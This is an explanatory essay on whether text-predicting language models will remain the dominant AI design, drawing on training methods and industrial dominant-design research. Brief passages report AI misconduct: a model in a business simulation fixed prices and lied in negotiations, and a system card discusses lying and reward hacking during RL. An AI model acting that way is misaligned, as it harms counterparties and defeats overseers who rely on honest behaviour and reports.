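# Will predictive language models remain the dominant AI design or give way to goal-directed agents?

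## Prediction, reinforcement learning and agency in today's AI systems

A large language model is a program that estimates what comes next in a text. The leading AI systems of 2026, among them Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, begin as text predictors. Their developers then train them further on conversations and on tasks whose results can be scored, and connect them to tools, so that they can write and test software or work on a problem for hours. Another approach is to train a system from the start to achieve goals, with language as one skill among others or with no language at all. Researchers disagree about whether the approach that starts from text will last. This matters for safety because some of them think a system that began by predicting human writing is easier to understand and control than one that learned only by pursuing goals.

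### Learning to predict text

The first stage of training is pretraining. Developers collect a very large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model that has only been through pretraining is a base model.

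Pretraining pushes down a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

θ stands for the parameters, N for the number of tokens predicted, x_i for the token at position i, and x_{<i} for the tokens before it. A position adds nothing to the loss if the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and adds more the closer that probability is to zero. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale. With natural logarithms, it is e raised to the power of the loss.

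In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". As an invented example, suppose that after "I" a model gives "really" a probability of 1/8, then gives "like" 1/2 and "chocolate" 1/4. The negative logarithms are 2.08, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average, 1.39, is the loss, and the perplexity is e^1.39, or 4. A better model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of about 1.16 and a perplexity of about 3.2. People sometimes read a perplexity of 4 as "four equally likely choices". In *Perplexity what it means*, Raschka accepts this only as an intuition, because the spread of probabilities varies a great deal from one position to the next.

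A model's perplexity also depends on how it is measured. In *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, the company Hugging Face tests GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on one text and gets a perplexity of 19.44 or 16.44, depending only on how much earlier text the model is given at each step. Perplexity is also hard to compare between models that split text into different tokens. Raschka notes that a low perplexity does not guarantee that a model is accurate, safe or able to follow an instruction.

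The usual reason for training models to predict text, given in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), is that accurate prediction requires abilities people want, even if nobody particularly wants a predictor. If a document contains the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution, a model can continue it reliably only if it can do long multiplication. Similarly, continuing a record of a chess game requires knowing the rules, and continuing a story requires working out what its characters are likely to do next. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), takes the stronger view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the industry's many other techniques are mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus.

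### Training on rewards

A base model can already serve as a crude assistant. Developers write the opening of a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, insert the user's question, and let the model continue the text. Marks and colleagues describe an early version from 2021 whose opening consisted of fourteen sample conversations. The model still only predicts text, but the opening makes a useful reply the most likely continuation.

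Post-training is all training that comes after pretraining. Some of it is still prediction, but on a narrower set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good replies and train the model to predict them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model instead produces its own output, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring output more likely. The score, called the reward, can come from human ratings, another model, or an automatic check, such as whether code the model wrote passes its tests.

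Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) documents the process for a coding model in some detail. Cursor makes programming tools. It started from Kimi K2.5, an existing base model with about a trillion parameters, continued the pretraining on a mixture of data that was mostly code, and then ran RL on a large set of software tasks. In each task the model receives a request x and takes a series of actions a₁, …, a_T, such as opening a file or running a command. Each action brings back a response y₁, …, y_T. The model's probabilities for its next action, given everything so far, make up its policy, written π_θ. In standard form, the objective is the expected reward:

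$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,\tau)\big], \qquad \tau=(a_1,y_1,\ldots,a_T,y_T)$$

R is the reward for the whole attempt τ, and the expectation is an average over tasks and over the attempts the model might make. Pretraining lowers L, whereas RL raises J. To raise J, Cursor has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the results. If one attempt in four fixes the bug and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempt more likely, because its reward is 0.75 above the average, and the actions in the other attempts less likely, because their rewards are 0.25 below it.

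Pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL) adjust the same network but grade it differently. Pretraining grades the model on existing text, which its outputs cannot change. In RL, the model's own actions determine what it sees next, and a reward at the end of an attempt counts towards every step in it. For example, opening a log file earns no reward by itself, but it becomes more likely because it helped in the attempts that succeeded. The consequences of actions therefore enter the training signal directly, which is the main reason people associate RL with agents.

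What earns the reward also matters a good deal. Cursor rewards correct, concise code that follows good engineering practice, and penalises behaviour such as creating a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished. Even so, during training the model began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, or to use the terminal instead of its other tools. Cursor watches for such habits and adds rewards to correct them when necessary.

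OpenAI and Anthropic both published curves of falling pretraining loss in late 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning (RL), the stage in which Anthropic's models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Pretraining and RL are still connected. When Cursor gave a smaller model three different amounts of extra pretraining and then an identical RL run, the versions with lower loss earned more reward.

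### Scaffolding, and one bug at three stages

A model by itself only turns text into more text. Scaffolding, which many engineers call a harness, is the ordinary software that lets the model do anything else. The scaffolding passes the model a task and a list of tools, carries out the tool calls the model writes, adds the results to the text, and runs the model again. Composer 2's scaffolding lets it read and edit files, run commands, and search the code and the web.

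One of Cursor's test problems shows what each stage contributes. A developer reports that a program succeeded on its second and third attempts at a job but still ended with a message that it had failed after three attempts. The developer points to some lines of code and the server logs, and asks for a fix. The code looks reasonable, and the logs include unrelated warnings. The fault is in esbuild, a tool that rewrites newer JavaScript into an older form. It mistranslates one declaration, so an error from the first attempt carries over into the later ones and is reported at the end. Cursor set this problem for agents, so what follows about the two simpler systems is inference.

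A base model that received the bug report as plain text would continue it with likely text, such as a reply from a colleague or a second bug report. The continuation might even be a correct diagnosis if the pretraining data contained a discussion of the same fault, but nothing steers the model towards one.

A chat assistant would treat the report as a request, explain the loop and propose a patch, probably a sensible one for the bugs such loops usually have. But it would have only the code in the message, and the cause is outside that code.

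An agent can read the logs, discard the warnings, inspect the translated code, make a change and run the program again to see whether the false error has gone. Scaffolding makes these steps possible, and a chat assistant inside the same scaffolding could take them too. RL makes it more likely that the steps come in an order that fixes the bug, since fixing bugs earned reward in training. This matters more as requests get vaguer and changes get larger. The median problem in Cursor's test set has a 390-character description and needs changes to 181 lines of code.

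According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply it. This is a fair first approximation, but the boundary between post-training and the harness has blurred. Cursor runs its RL inside the same harness that customers use. On long tasks, Composer 2 summarises its own progress to save space, and the final reward also applies to those summaries, so the model learns to write ones that help it finish.

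### What makes a system goal-directed

A goal-directed agent is a system that acts over many steps and chooses its actions for the outcomes it expects. Marks and colleagues roughly define an agent as a system that prefers some future states to others, works out what its actions would lead to, and acts to bring about the states it prefers. Researchers disagree about the definition, including whether behaviour is enough or something inside the system has to represent the goal.

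On any of these definitions, it makes sense to treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. A thermostat reliably brings about a certain temperature without reasoning. A chess program reasons many moves ahead, but only about a board. The agent with the esbuild bug keeps the same aim while it changes its methods, at least until the task is over. Marks and colleagues describe a case further along the scale, a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business with instructions from people to maximise profit. The model agreed with other sellers to fix prices, a method it came up with itself, and lied in negotiations to lower its costs.

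A system's goals cannot be inferred from its training objective alone. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, but this does not show that the resulting system has the goal of getting reward, or any goal beyond its current task. Training on prediction does not rule out goal-directed behaviour either. Much text describes people pursuing aims, and a model that predicts their actions well can produce the next step of a plan.

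### Three different shifts

The question of whether agents will displace predictive language models runs together three changes that can happen separately.

In a shift in use, people take a predictive model and run it as an agent, through scaffolding. In a shift in training, the model still starts from prediction, but reward for results shapes more and more of what it does. In a shift in architecture, developers stop starting from a text-predicting model at all. ("Architecture" often refers to the internal layout of a neural network. Here it means the basic design of the whole system, so a new kind of network that still learned by predicting text would not count.)

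| System | Runs as an agent? | Does reward for results shape it? | Starts from text prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early chat model inside scaffolding | Yes | Slightly | Yes |
| A model with heavy RL on mathematics that gives one answer per question | Barely | Heavily | Yes |
| Composer 2 | Yes | Heavily | Yes |
| A game-playing program that learns only from wins and losses | Yes | Entirely | No |
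| A model that learns from video to predict how a scene will change | No | No | No |

People tend to forget the possibility in the last row, that a design could replace language models and be less of an agent than they are. The claim that agents have already taken over is therefore compatible with the claim that language models are as dominant as ever, because the first is about how systems are used and the second is about their architecture.

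By late 2026, the shift toward using AI as agents is well under way. Cursor says software agents came into wide use within about a year. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest model designed three working electronic devices from scratch and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Agents also act on Anthropic's own systems, and the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to track how well people oversee them and how much of the company's AI research is now done by AI.

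The shift in training is harder to measure from outside. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near doubling in the rate of progress to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to RL and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The timing suggests a connection, though other things changed in those years too. OpenAI was also working to extend RL to longer tasks with results that are harder to check, according to an interview with Pachocki that The Transcript Desk published as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. Developers publish little about how they divide training between stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, covers post-training in a single sentence about making the model an assistant that acts on the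 company's stated values. Its account of the training process does not say how much computing power each stage used. The card later discusses lying and reward hacking (earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend) in the model's RL environments, so RL was clearly part of the process.

These products show no sign of a shift in architecture. The same card describes pretraining followed by post-training, and in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next model's card, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in the card's description of training. At OpenAI, Pachocki still treats progress in training better predictors as the key to understanding how AI advances.

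## How dominant designs form and fall in other industries

The leading AI systems of 2026 all start from text prediction, but that alone is weak evidence that their successors will. Other industries have also converged on one basic design, and some later dropped it. Researchers who study innovation use the term "dominant design" for a product design that most makers in an industry adopt and then improve in small steps. Cars are the usual example. Early cars ran on petrol, steam or electricity, had a steering wheel or a tiller, and had wooden or metal bodies. The industry then settled on a petrol engine, mounted on a frame, that drove the wheels through a transmission. Henderson and Clark (1990) point out in *Architectural Innovation* that engineers after that did not reconsider the petrol engine every time they designed a new car.

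### From changing the product to changing the factory

The theory of dominant designs goes back to William Abernathy and James Utterback, management scholars who studied cars and other manufactured goods in the 1970s. They separated innovation in the product (what a company sells) from innovation in the process (how it is made), because the two tend to peak at different times. In *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries*, Utterback rejects the older picture in which a company has a technology, invests in it and takes the results to market. That picture leaves out how much companies change as they age.

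Abernathy and Utterback divide an industry's life into three phases. In the fluid phase, nobody knows what the product should be, so companies compete by trying different versions. *Interaction of design hierarchies* (Clark, 1985) describes production at this stage as flexible, labour-intensive and somewhat erratic. It needs to be flexible because next year's product may look nothing like this year's. In the transitional phase, some design choices become standard and production volumes rise. By the specific phase, the product hardly changes, and companies buy specialised machinery and compete on cost and reliability. They still improve the product, but often in ways only a specialist would notice.

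Once a design is stable, manufacturers can justify buying expensive machinery that makes only that design. The machinery then makes the design cheaper to produce and more expensive to abandon. Widespread adoption alone can also make a design hard to abandon, as with the QWERTY keyboard.

This suggests a rough test for AI. The industry is still in the fluid phase if developers mostly argue about what the product should be, and has left that phase if they mostly argue about how to make the same product more cheaply.

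### Cement, glass and minicomputers

In *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Design* (1990), Anderson and Tushman studied what happens after a technical breakthrough, using the histories of cement (1888 to 1980), glass (1893 to 1980) and minicomputers (1958 to 1982). In their model, a breakthrough starts an "era of ferment", in which companies bring out competing versions. One version becomes the standard, and small improvements follow until another breakthrough starts the cycle again.

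The industries mostly followed this pattern. Where patents were not important, a single standard generally followed each breakthrough, and sales always peaked after the standard emerged. The original form of the breakthrough never became the standard, and the winning version fell short of the best technical performance available at the time.

Anderson and Tushman expected the length of the contest between designs to depend on whether a breakthrough built on companies' existing skills or made those skills worthless. They predicted a longer contest when it made skills worthless, with newcomers setting the eventual standard. When it built on existing skills, they expected a shorter contest, won by companies already in the industry, and they expected each further breakthrough of that kind to bring an even shorter one. The data supported the general idea that both the length of the contest and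 the type of company that set the standard depended on what the breakthrough did to existing skills.

This applies fairly naturally to the shifts AI might go through. Adding more reinforcement learning to a pretrained model builds on what the leading developers already have, including their base models, their hardware and most of their staff's experience. A system that learned only from video, or only from rewards in simulated worlds, would make their text collections and much of that experience less valuable. If AI followed the pattern, today's leaders would manage a shift in training quickly, while a shift in architecture would bring a longer contest that newcomers might win. But three industries are weak evidence for a prediction about AI, especially since none of them made anything much like it.

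The finding that the original breakthrough never became the standard does not settle whether language models will be replaced. The first large language models have already given way to versions with post-training, tools and scaffolding, so an agent built on a language model would fit the pattern, as would a system with no language model in it.

### Why the leading makers of chip equipment kept losing

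A dominant design can also change without any of its parts becoming obsolete. Henderson and Clark studied this because some apparently minor changes had badly damaged strong companies. Xerox, for example, invented the core technologies of the plain-paper copier. In the mid-1970s, competitors brought out smaller copiers that needed little new science, but Xerox took almost eight years to respond and lost half its market share in that time.

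Henderson and Clark classify innovations by whether they change the ideas behind a product's components and whether they change how those components fit together. For a company that makes large electric ceiling fans, a better blade is an incremental innovation because it changes neither. Central air conditioning is a radical innovation because it changes both. A modular innovation changes the idea behind a component but not its links to the others, as when telephone makers replaced an analogue dialling device with a digital one. A portable fan is an architectural innovation because it still has a blade, a motor and a control system, but they interact differently now that everything is smaller and sits in the room. Henderson and Clark treat the differences between these types as matters of degree.

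Henderson and Clark's term "architectural" means something different from "architecture" in the phrase "shift in architecture" as applied to AI. In their scheme, replacing the language model with something else would be a modular or radical innovation. An architectural innovation is closer to a shift in use, which keeps the same model and changes what it is connected to.

To test the idea, Henderson and Clark spent two years studying companies that made photolithographic aligners, machines used in chip-making. They collected the sales and development costs of every product project from 1962 to 1986, interviewed more than a hundred people, and sent the resulting histories to the interviewees for correction.

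An aligner shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The light changes the coating where it lands, so the chip maker can strip those areas away and work on the silicon underneath. A chip may need twenty layers made this way, and each has to line up with the one before. The earliest machines pressed the mask against the wafer, which was simple but could damage both. Four later generations arranged the same basic parts in new ways.

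| Generation | What changed | Leading maker, with its share of sales | Share of an earlier leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | (Starting point) | Cobilt, 44% | |
| Proximity aligner | A small gap separates mask and wafer | Canon, 67% | Kasper, 8% |
| Scanning projection aligner | Mirrors scan an image of the mask onto the wafer | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation stepper | A lens projects the image onto one patch of the wafer after another | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
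| Second-generation stepper | Larger lenses, with a fresh alignment at each patch | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

The shares are based on each generation's total sales up to 1986, adjusted for inflation. Nikon's machine was still new then, so its figure is the least reliable. In every transition, a different company took the lead, and the old leader had nearly always invested heavily in the new generation.

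Henderson and Clark's most detailed case is Kasper Instruments, which supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. In five years, its skilled engineers had cut the smallest pattern their machines could print from fifteen microns to five. Also in 1973, Kasper sold the first contact aligner that could work with a gap between the mask and the wafer, well before Canon's machine made proximity printing common.

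The trouble was the mechanism that set the gap between the mask and the wafer. In a contact aligner, it only held the two apart while the operator lined them up. They touched during exposure, so small errors in the gap made almost no difference. In a proximity aligner, the mechanism has to hold the mask at exactly the right distance, and exactly parallel, during exposure. Its accuracy depends as much on its connections to the rest of the machine as on its own design. Kasper treated the proximity aligner as a contact aligner with an extra feature and modified the old mechanism only slightly.

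Customers then complained about accuracy. Kasper blamed customers' errors in processing the wafers, which had been the usual cause of trouble with contact aligners. When Canon released its own machine, a team at Kasper examined it and concluded it was just a copy. The team had used its normal checklist for contact aligners, which gave no weight to the gap mechanism, Canon's real advance. Kasper's sales fell until it left the industry in 1981.

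Other leading firms made related mistakes. Perkin-Elmer's engineers correctly forecast how each component of the stepper would improve, but missed how better lenses and coatings would work together. GCA, too, dismissed Nikon's stepper as a copy. Even after GCA understood the threat, it struggled to respond because it organised its engineers by component, and few were responsible for how the components interacted.

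Henderson and Clark think success caused these failures. Once a design is stable, nobody at a company needs to think about how the parts fit together, because that knowledge is built into habits such as who meets whom each week, which information people ignore, and which fixes they try first. These habits save much effort while the design lasts. A radical innovation makes it obvious that everyone has to learn something new, but an architectural innovation looks familiar, so established companies keep their old habits, while newcomers have fewer to unlearn.

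This explanation is probably incomplete. Kasper also had trouble with automatic alignment and high-volume manufacturing, and changed its top management several times. Henderson and Clark acknowledge this but still consider the outdated knowledge critical.

An AI company that saw an agent as a chat model with a few extra tools would repeat Kasper's mistake. The leaders appear to have avoided it so far. Anthropic and OpenAI made chat assistants first and now make agents. Cursor, a newcomer to training models, trained its model inside its own scaffolding, which is roughly what Henderson and Clark would expect of a newcomer.

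The leading aligner companies changed, but each time the machines still used visible light, masks and wafer stages. The radical alternatives were machines that used X-rays, ion beams or electron beams, and in 1990 these were still not widely used in full-scale production. By analogy, a different company could come to lead AI while text prediction remains the dominant design.

Henderson and Clark describe a carmaker whose engineers used their normal methods in the 1970s to design a bonnet in a new, thinner steel. In tests, the engine's vibrations made it shake. The methods had worked well with the old steel, but nobody quite knew why, so nobody could predict that they would fail with the new one. AI developers may be in a similar position with some of the methods that make chat models behave well. If they do not know why a method works, they cannot be sure that it will still work when the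 same model acts on its own for hours.

### Technologies that stall and recover

People often expect a technology's performance to follow an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then leveling off. They expect a new technology to start below the old one, overtake it once and stay ahead. If this pattern were reliable, a plateau in language models would be a sign that another design was about to pass them.

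In 2005 the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested whether technologies improve along a single S-curve, using 14 technologies from four industries. They found that they did not. Performance tended to stay flat for a long time and then jump, and the paths of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once or never crossed. In a lighting example Sood and Tellis described later, gas discharge lamps stagnated for many years and fell behind arc discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas discharge lamps back in front. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait and compared it with smoother rules such as Moore's law.

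A plateau in performance is therefore poor evidence that a design can't improve further. The speed-up that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 could well be a step of this kind, in which reinforcement learning renewed progress in an existing design. But rivals to language models that look stagnant now may also improve suddenly. Neural networks were out of favour for years before they became the dominant approach to AI in the 2010s.

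### What is the core of the present AI design?

Whether a change counts as displacement depends on which part of the design is essential. In 2006 Johann Peter Murmann and Koen Frenken proposed treating a product as a hierarchy of parts within parts and counting how many of the product's functions each part affects. They call this number pleiotropy, the biologist's word for one gene affecting several traits. Parts with high pleiotropy are core, and parts with low pleiotropy are peripheral. A car's engine is core because it affects the car's speed, range, weight, noise and price, while the ashtray is peripheral.

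Core parts are hard to change for the same reason. A new engine that improves the range may also add weight and raise the price, and engineers then have to redesign the parts around it. On this account, an industry has a dominant design if its makers keep the same core, however much they change the peripheral parts.

In present AI systems there are at least three candidates for the core.

One candidate for AI's dominant design is the transformer, the type of neural network inside nearly all large language models. It computes each token's meaning in context by drawing directly on other tokens in the text. Another candidate is the objective of predicting text. The broadest is large-scale learning in general, in which developers train a network with a great deal of data and computing power so that it learns a solution, instead of writing one by hand.

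| What becomes the standard design | If the core is the transformer | If the core is text prediction | If the core is large-scale learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new type of network that predicts the same text | Displaced | Not displaced | Not displaced |
| A transformer that learns from video how scenes change | Not displaced | Displaced | Not displaced |
| A transformer that learns only from rewards in simulated worlds | Not displaced | Displaced | Not displaced |
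| A program that people write mostly by hand | Displaced | Displaced | Displaced |

People could agree on what happened and still disagree about whether language models had lost, because they define the current design differently. Someone who defines it as the transformer would call a new type of network a revolution, even if it were trained on the same text and behaved in much the same way. But if the design is large-scale learning, one could say it had won even after text predictors had disappeared.

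Text prediction is the most useful choice of core component when the question is safety. A new type of network might change a model's speed, its cost and the amount of text it can handle at once, but developers could still use the same training text, the same post-training conversations and probably much of the same scaffolding. Without text prediction, they would need different data and a different measure of progress, and the system would no longer begin with habits learned from human writing. The argument that current systems are comparatively safe rests largely on those habits. Murmann and Frenken's test does not by itself settle which components are core, because the result depends on which functions are listed. An engineer who cares mainly about speed and cost would also count the transformer as core.

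The table leaves out the hardest case, a system that starts as a text predictor but gets most of its training from rewards. Such a system still has the core in one sense, but if later training overwrote most of what it learned in pretraining, the text predictor would be little more than a convenient starting point. Deciding whether that has happened requires measuring how much of the finished system's abilities and behaviour still come from pretraining.

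### Does AI have a dominant design yet?

Most management scholars who have addressed the question say that AI does not yet have a dominant design. In *The Emergence of Dominant Designs in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferràs-Hernández, Nylund and Brem (2023) combined theories from economics, operations and strategy and described an ongoing battle between designs. They expected business models to matter as much as technology in the eventual design, and expected companies to sell AI as a service. The second forecast has held up reasonably well, but it would apply to almost any kind of AI system.

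Karim Lakhani, a professor at Harvard Business School, took a similar view in a 2026 essay quoted by the investment firm Marcellus. Lakhani compares AI with the early car industry and calls the present a period of "structured ferment". Many companies are entering, few have dropped out, and the final form of the product is unclear. Lakhani also considers it an open question whether transformers will be the dominant design or one branch among several. Some companies may already be building leads in computing power, distribution and experience that others will find hard to match, so the future leaders could emerge before a dominant design does.

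MIT Sloan Management Review's *Building on AI's Unfinished Foundation* describes the technology, industry and institutions around AI as unsettled. It advises companies to invest in assets that would survive changes in them.

However, there is a good case that pretraining on text has become part of a dominant design. A dominant design includes basic choices that engineers stop revisiting, and by late 2026 pretraining on text looks like one of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor compete hard, but all of their leading models start from it, and their engineers focus on better data, more computing power and better post-training. Henderson and Clark describe the same pattern in industries after a dominant design has appeared.

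Counting AI companies may not show whether the field has a dominant design. In a 1993 study of eight industries, Utterback and Fernando Suarez found that the number of companies rose at first, peaked around the time a dominant design emerged, and then fell. By that pattern, Lakhani's observation that companies are still entering AI in large numbers suggests that it has no dominant design. But many of the newcomers build products on existing models, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, rather than propose a new way to make one. Their arrival is evidence of disagreement about how to use language models, not about how to make them.

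A more direct approach is to measure whether companies are working on the same things. Watanabe and Shimizu (2024), in *Mainstream Formation and Competitive Dynamics in the Computer Graphics Industry*, did this for graphics processing, the field that produced the chips on which much of modern AI runs. They used software to work out the mix of technical topics in each of 4,032 American patents from 1975 to 2015, then measured how far each organisation's mix was from the field's average that year. A small average distance meant that research was converging.

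The number of organisations with patents grew when research was spread out and shrank when it was converging, and changes in convergence came before changes in the number of organisations. Watanabe and Shimizu connect this with the idea, from Suarez and colleagues, that an industry agrees on a dominant category before it agrees on a dominant design. A category is a shared understanding of what kind of thing everyone is making. Outsiders can see from it that there is an industry to enter, while a dominant design usually means that the chance to enter is closing. The study covers one narrow class of patents and cannot show that convergence drove anyone out. The distinction is still helpful for AI, where "AI agent" is clearly a category by now but companies differ a good deal about how to build one.

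The two sides are partly talking about different levels of the product. AI very probably has a dominant design for making a base model, which is to train a transformer to predict a huge amount of text. It does not yet have one for the finished system, because developers have not settled how much reinforcement learning to use, how to store memory or how much to let an agent do without asking. Lakhani is right that the industry is unsettled, but showing that text prediction is unsettled too would require separate evidence.

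### How far the comparison holds

The industrial cases are not a random sample. Henderson and Clark chose aligners partly because that industry offered several examples of architectural innovation upsetting the leaders. Their study is useful for learning how such upsets happen, but it cannot show how often, because it leaves out industries in which the leaders noticed the change and coped. Studies of long-lived industries such as cement have a related problem. Researchers rarely write hundred-year histories of products that died before anyone agreed on a design, so the surviving record probably makes agreement look more inevitable than it is.

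Dominant designs also look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. A researcher in 1990 could look back and see which type of minicomputer had won. Nobody can do that yet for AI, and a design that looks settled in 2026 could turn out to be just one competitor in a long era of ferment.

Dominant designs may change faster in AI than in older industries. Cement makers had to build new kilns to change their process, and the record of their industry covers nearly a century. A company that uses AI can sometimes switch to a different model in an afternoon. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) divides the history of AI since 1943 into five eras of slow change separated by sudden jumps, and finds four shorter epochs within the current era. If these divisions are right, the cycles are getting much shorter, but they are not strong evidence,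 because recent events always look more distinct than old ones and anyone drawing such boundaries has a lot of freedom in where to put them. Faster cycles are still plausible for anything that companies can change in software, but less so for training the largest models, which requires data centres that are as slow to build as any factory.

The theory fits AI least comfortably in its assumption that engineers can say what the components are and how they connect. They can for a fan, but in a trained network, training decides much of this, and it can also shape connections outside the network. For example, Cursor's model learned to write summaries during long tasks that link one stretch of work to the next, and no engineer specified what those links should contain. Kasper's engineers could have taken Canon's machine apart and found the better gap mechanism, had they known to look for it, but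 an AI company whose rival has a better agent may have nothing comparable to take apart.

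## The case that language models will stay dominant

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made the most detailed case that AI will keep developing along its present lines in a plan for safety research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the "current paradigm" will remain the dominant way of making AI more capable for the foreseeable future, and looks mainly at evidence for the years up to 2030. The assumption is partly practical, since it is hard to design safeguards without some idea of how the system will work. But much of the plan depends on it, and many of the plan's methods would no longer be appropriate if a new paradigm took over. If progress stalled, the plan would matter less, but there would also be less danger.

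### Six claims about the current paradigm

The assumption could fail if progress stalled before AI became capable of severe harm, or if researchers switched to another paradigm. Shah and colleagues make three claims against the first possibility, then three against the second.

1. **More computing power, more data and better algorithms have driven long-run progress.** The computing power that went into the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. The amount needed to train a language model to a fixed standard halved about every eight months.
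2. **These inputs can plausibly keep growing at similar rates until 2030.** The main evidence is a 2024 study led by Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI. It looked at electricity, chips, data and the minimum time a training step takes, and found that none of them should prevent a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's.
3. **Growth in the inputs will keep producing more capable systems.** This is mostly extrapolation from the first claim.
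4. **Any new paradigm would start far behind in money and expertise.** Developers have built their infrastructure for the present approach, and universities and companies have trained a workforce for it.
5. **While the present approach works, few organisations will pay for research into alternatives.** Such research is riskier, takes longer to pay off and could leave existing investments stranded.
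6. **No mature alternative comes close.** Shah and colleagues knew of no rival, even an early one, that was nearly competitive.

Together, the two growth rates in the first claim multiply the effective computing power behind the largest models by about eleven each year. That pace makes the second claim look the most fragile. Even computing power alone, which grows fourfold each year, is growing faster than mobile phone use did in the 1980s, when it doubled each year at its peak. Sevilla's study found that such growth was technically possible, but someone still has to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it. The third claim has held up well so far. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026).

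Shah and colleagues raise a good objection to their own fifth claim. If the price of a leading system keeps multiplying, cheaper ways to get the same abilities become more attractive. The cost of training the largest systems grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 to 2024, and five more years at that rate would multiply it by about 80. Shah and colleagues still expect the current paradigm to attract the vast majority of research money, though they do not estimate how high costs would have to rise to change that.

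### A very broad definition

The six claims give less support to the dominance of language models than they seem to, because they are about a current paradigm that is much broader than language models. Shah and colleagues define this paradigm by three ideas: scaling up computing power and data, using learning and search to turn them into abilities, and finding algorithms that do so more efficiently. Their two examples are large language models and deep reinforcement learning combined with search, as in AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go in 2016. AlphaGo first learned from human games, but a later version learned only by playing against itself. The paradigm also includes language models that act as agents through tools and scaffolding.

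Under this definition, all three shifts that could displace today's systems might happen without ending the paradigm. Developers could run every model as an agent, train it mostly on rewards, or train it on video instead of text. Shah and colleagues mention two developments that would violate their assumption if either became dominant. One is a return to systems that make little use of learning, such as the expert systems of the 1980s, whose rules people wrote by hand. The other is mind uploading, or copying human brains into software. Almost nobody who predicts the end of language models has either in mind.

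The six claims therefore support large-scale learning, and only some of the evidence is specific to text. In 2020, for example, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of language models follows a power law, falling by about the same percentage with each tenfold increase in computing power. But much of the evidence comes from Go, speech recognition and computer vision, so it would be just as encouraging to someone building a rival to language models. Language models' head start in money and expertise is also smaller against a rival that needs similar chips and engineers, although how much of the investment could be reused is a separate question. Shah and colleagues call their argument "not decisive", because history has many paradigm shifts and they cannot know about every line of research.

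### Why a laboratory would stay with text prediction

The blogger Scott Alexander makes a narrower argument, about incentives, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He thinks new paradigms were useful in the past when an old one could no longer efficiently turn more computing power into better results. Language models still can, and while that lasts, a leading laboratory has little to gain from risking a very expensive training run on an unproven design, and a lot to lose if rivals stay with the proven one.

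Alexander expects that if progress in language models stalled, a few months of confusion would follow. Laboratories would try the alternatives that researchers had already proposed, find one that worked, and continue scaling from where language models had stopped.

This is only a conditional defence of language models. Alexander wrote the essay to persuade people that a need for new ideas would not delay powerful AI by much, and gives a one-in-four chance of an advance as big as the language model within three years. The argument about incentives concerns companies that are already ahead. A newcomer with no chance of winning at language models has less to lose from trying something else, which fits Anderson and Tushman's prediction about newcomers. The caution that keeps laboratories from dropping text prediction also favours adding more reinforcement learning, because they can add it gradually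 to a model that already works.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a technical reason to expect prediction to remain central. He describes training a predictor as equivalent to training a compressor, and regards most other methods as ways to harness the intelligence that prediction produces. A compressor makes a file smaller by giving short codes to likely content and long codes to unlikely content. In an ideal code, a token to which the model gives probability p takes up −log₂ p bits. In the earlier example, the model gave the last three words of "I really like chocolate" probabilities of 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4, so they would take up 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 bits. The better model, which gave "chocolate" a probability of 1/2, would need only 5.

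Any regularity in text, whether in spelling, arithmetic or human behavior, can help a model predict the text and so encode it in fewer bits. If most of an agent's intelligence comes from learning such regularities, better agents make the underlying predictor more valuable, because they gain more from improvements to it.

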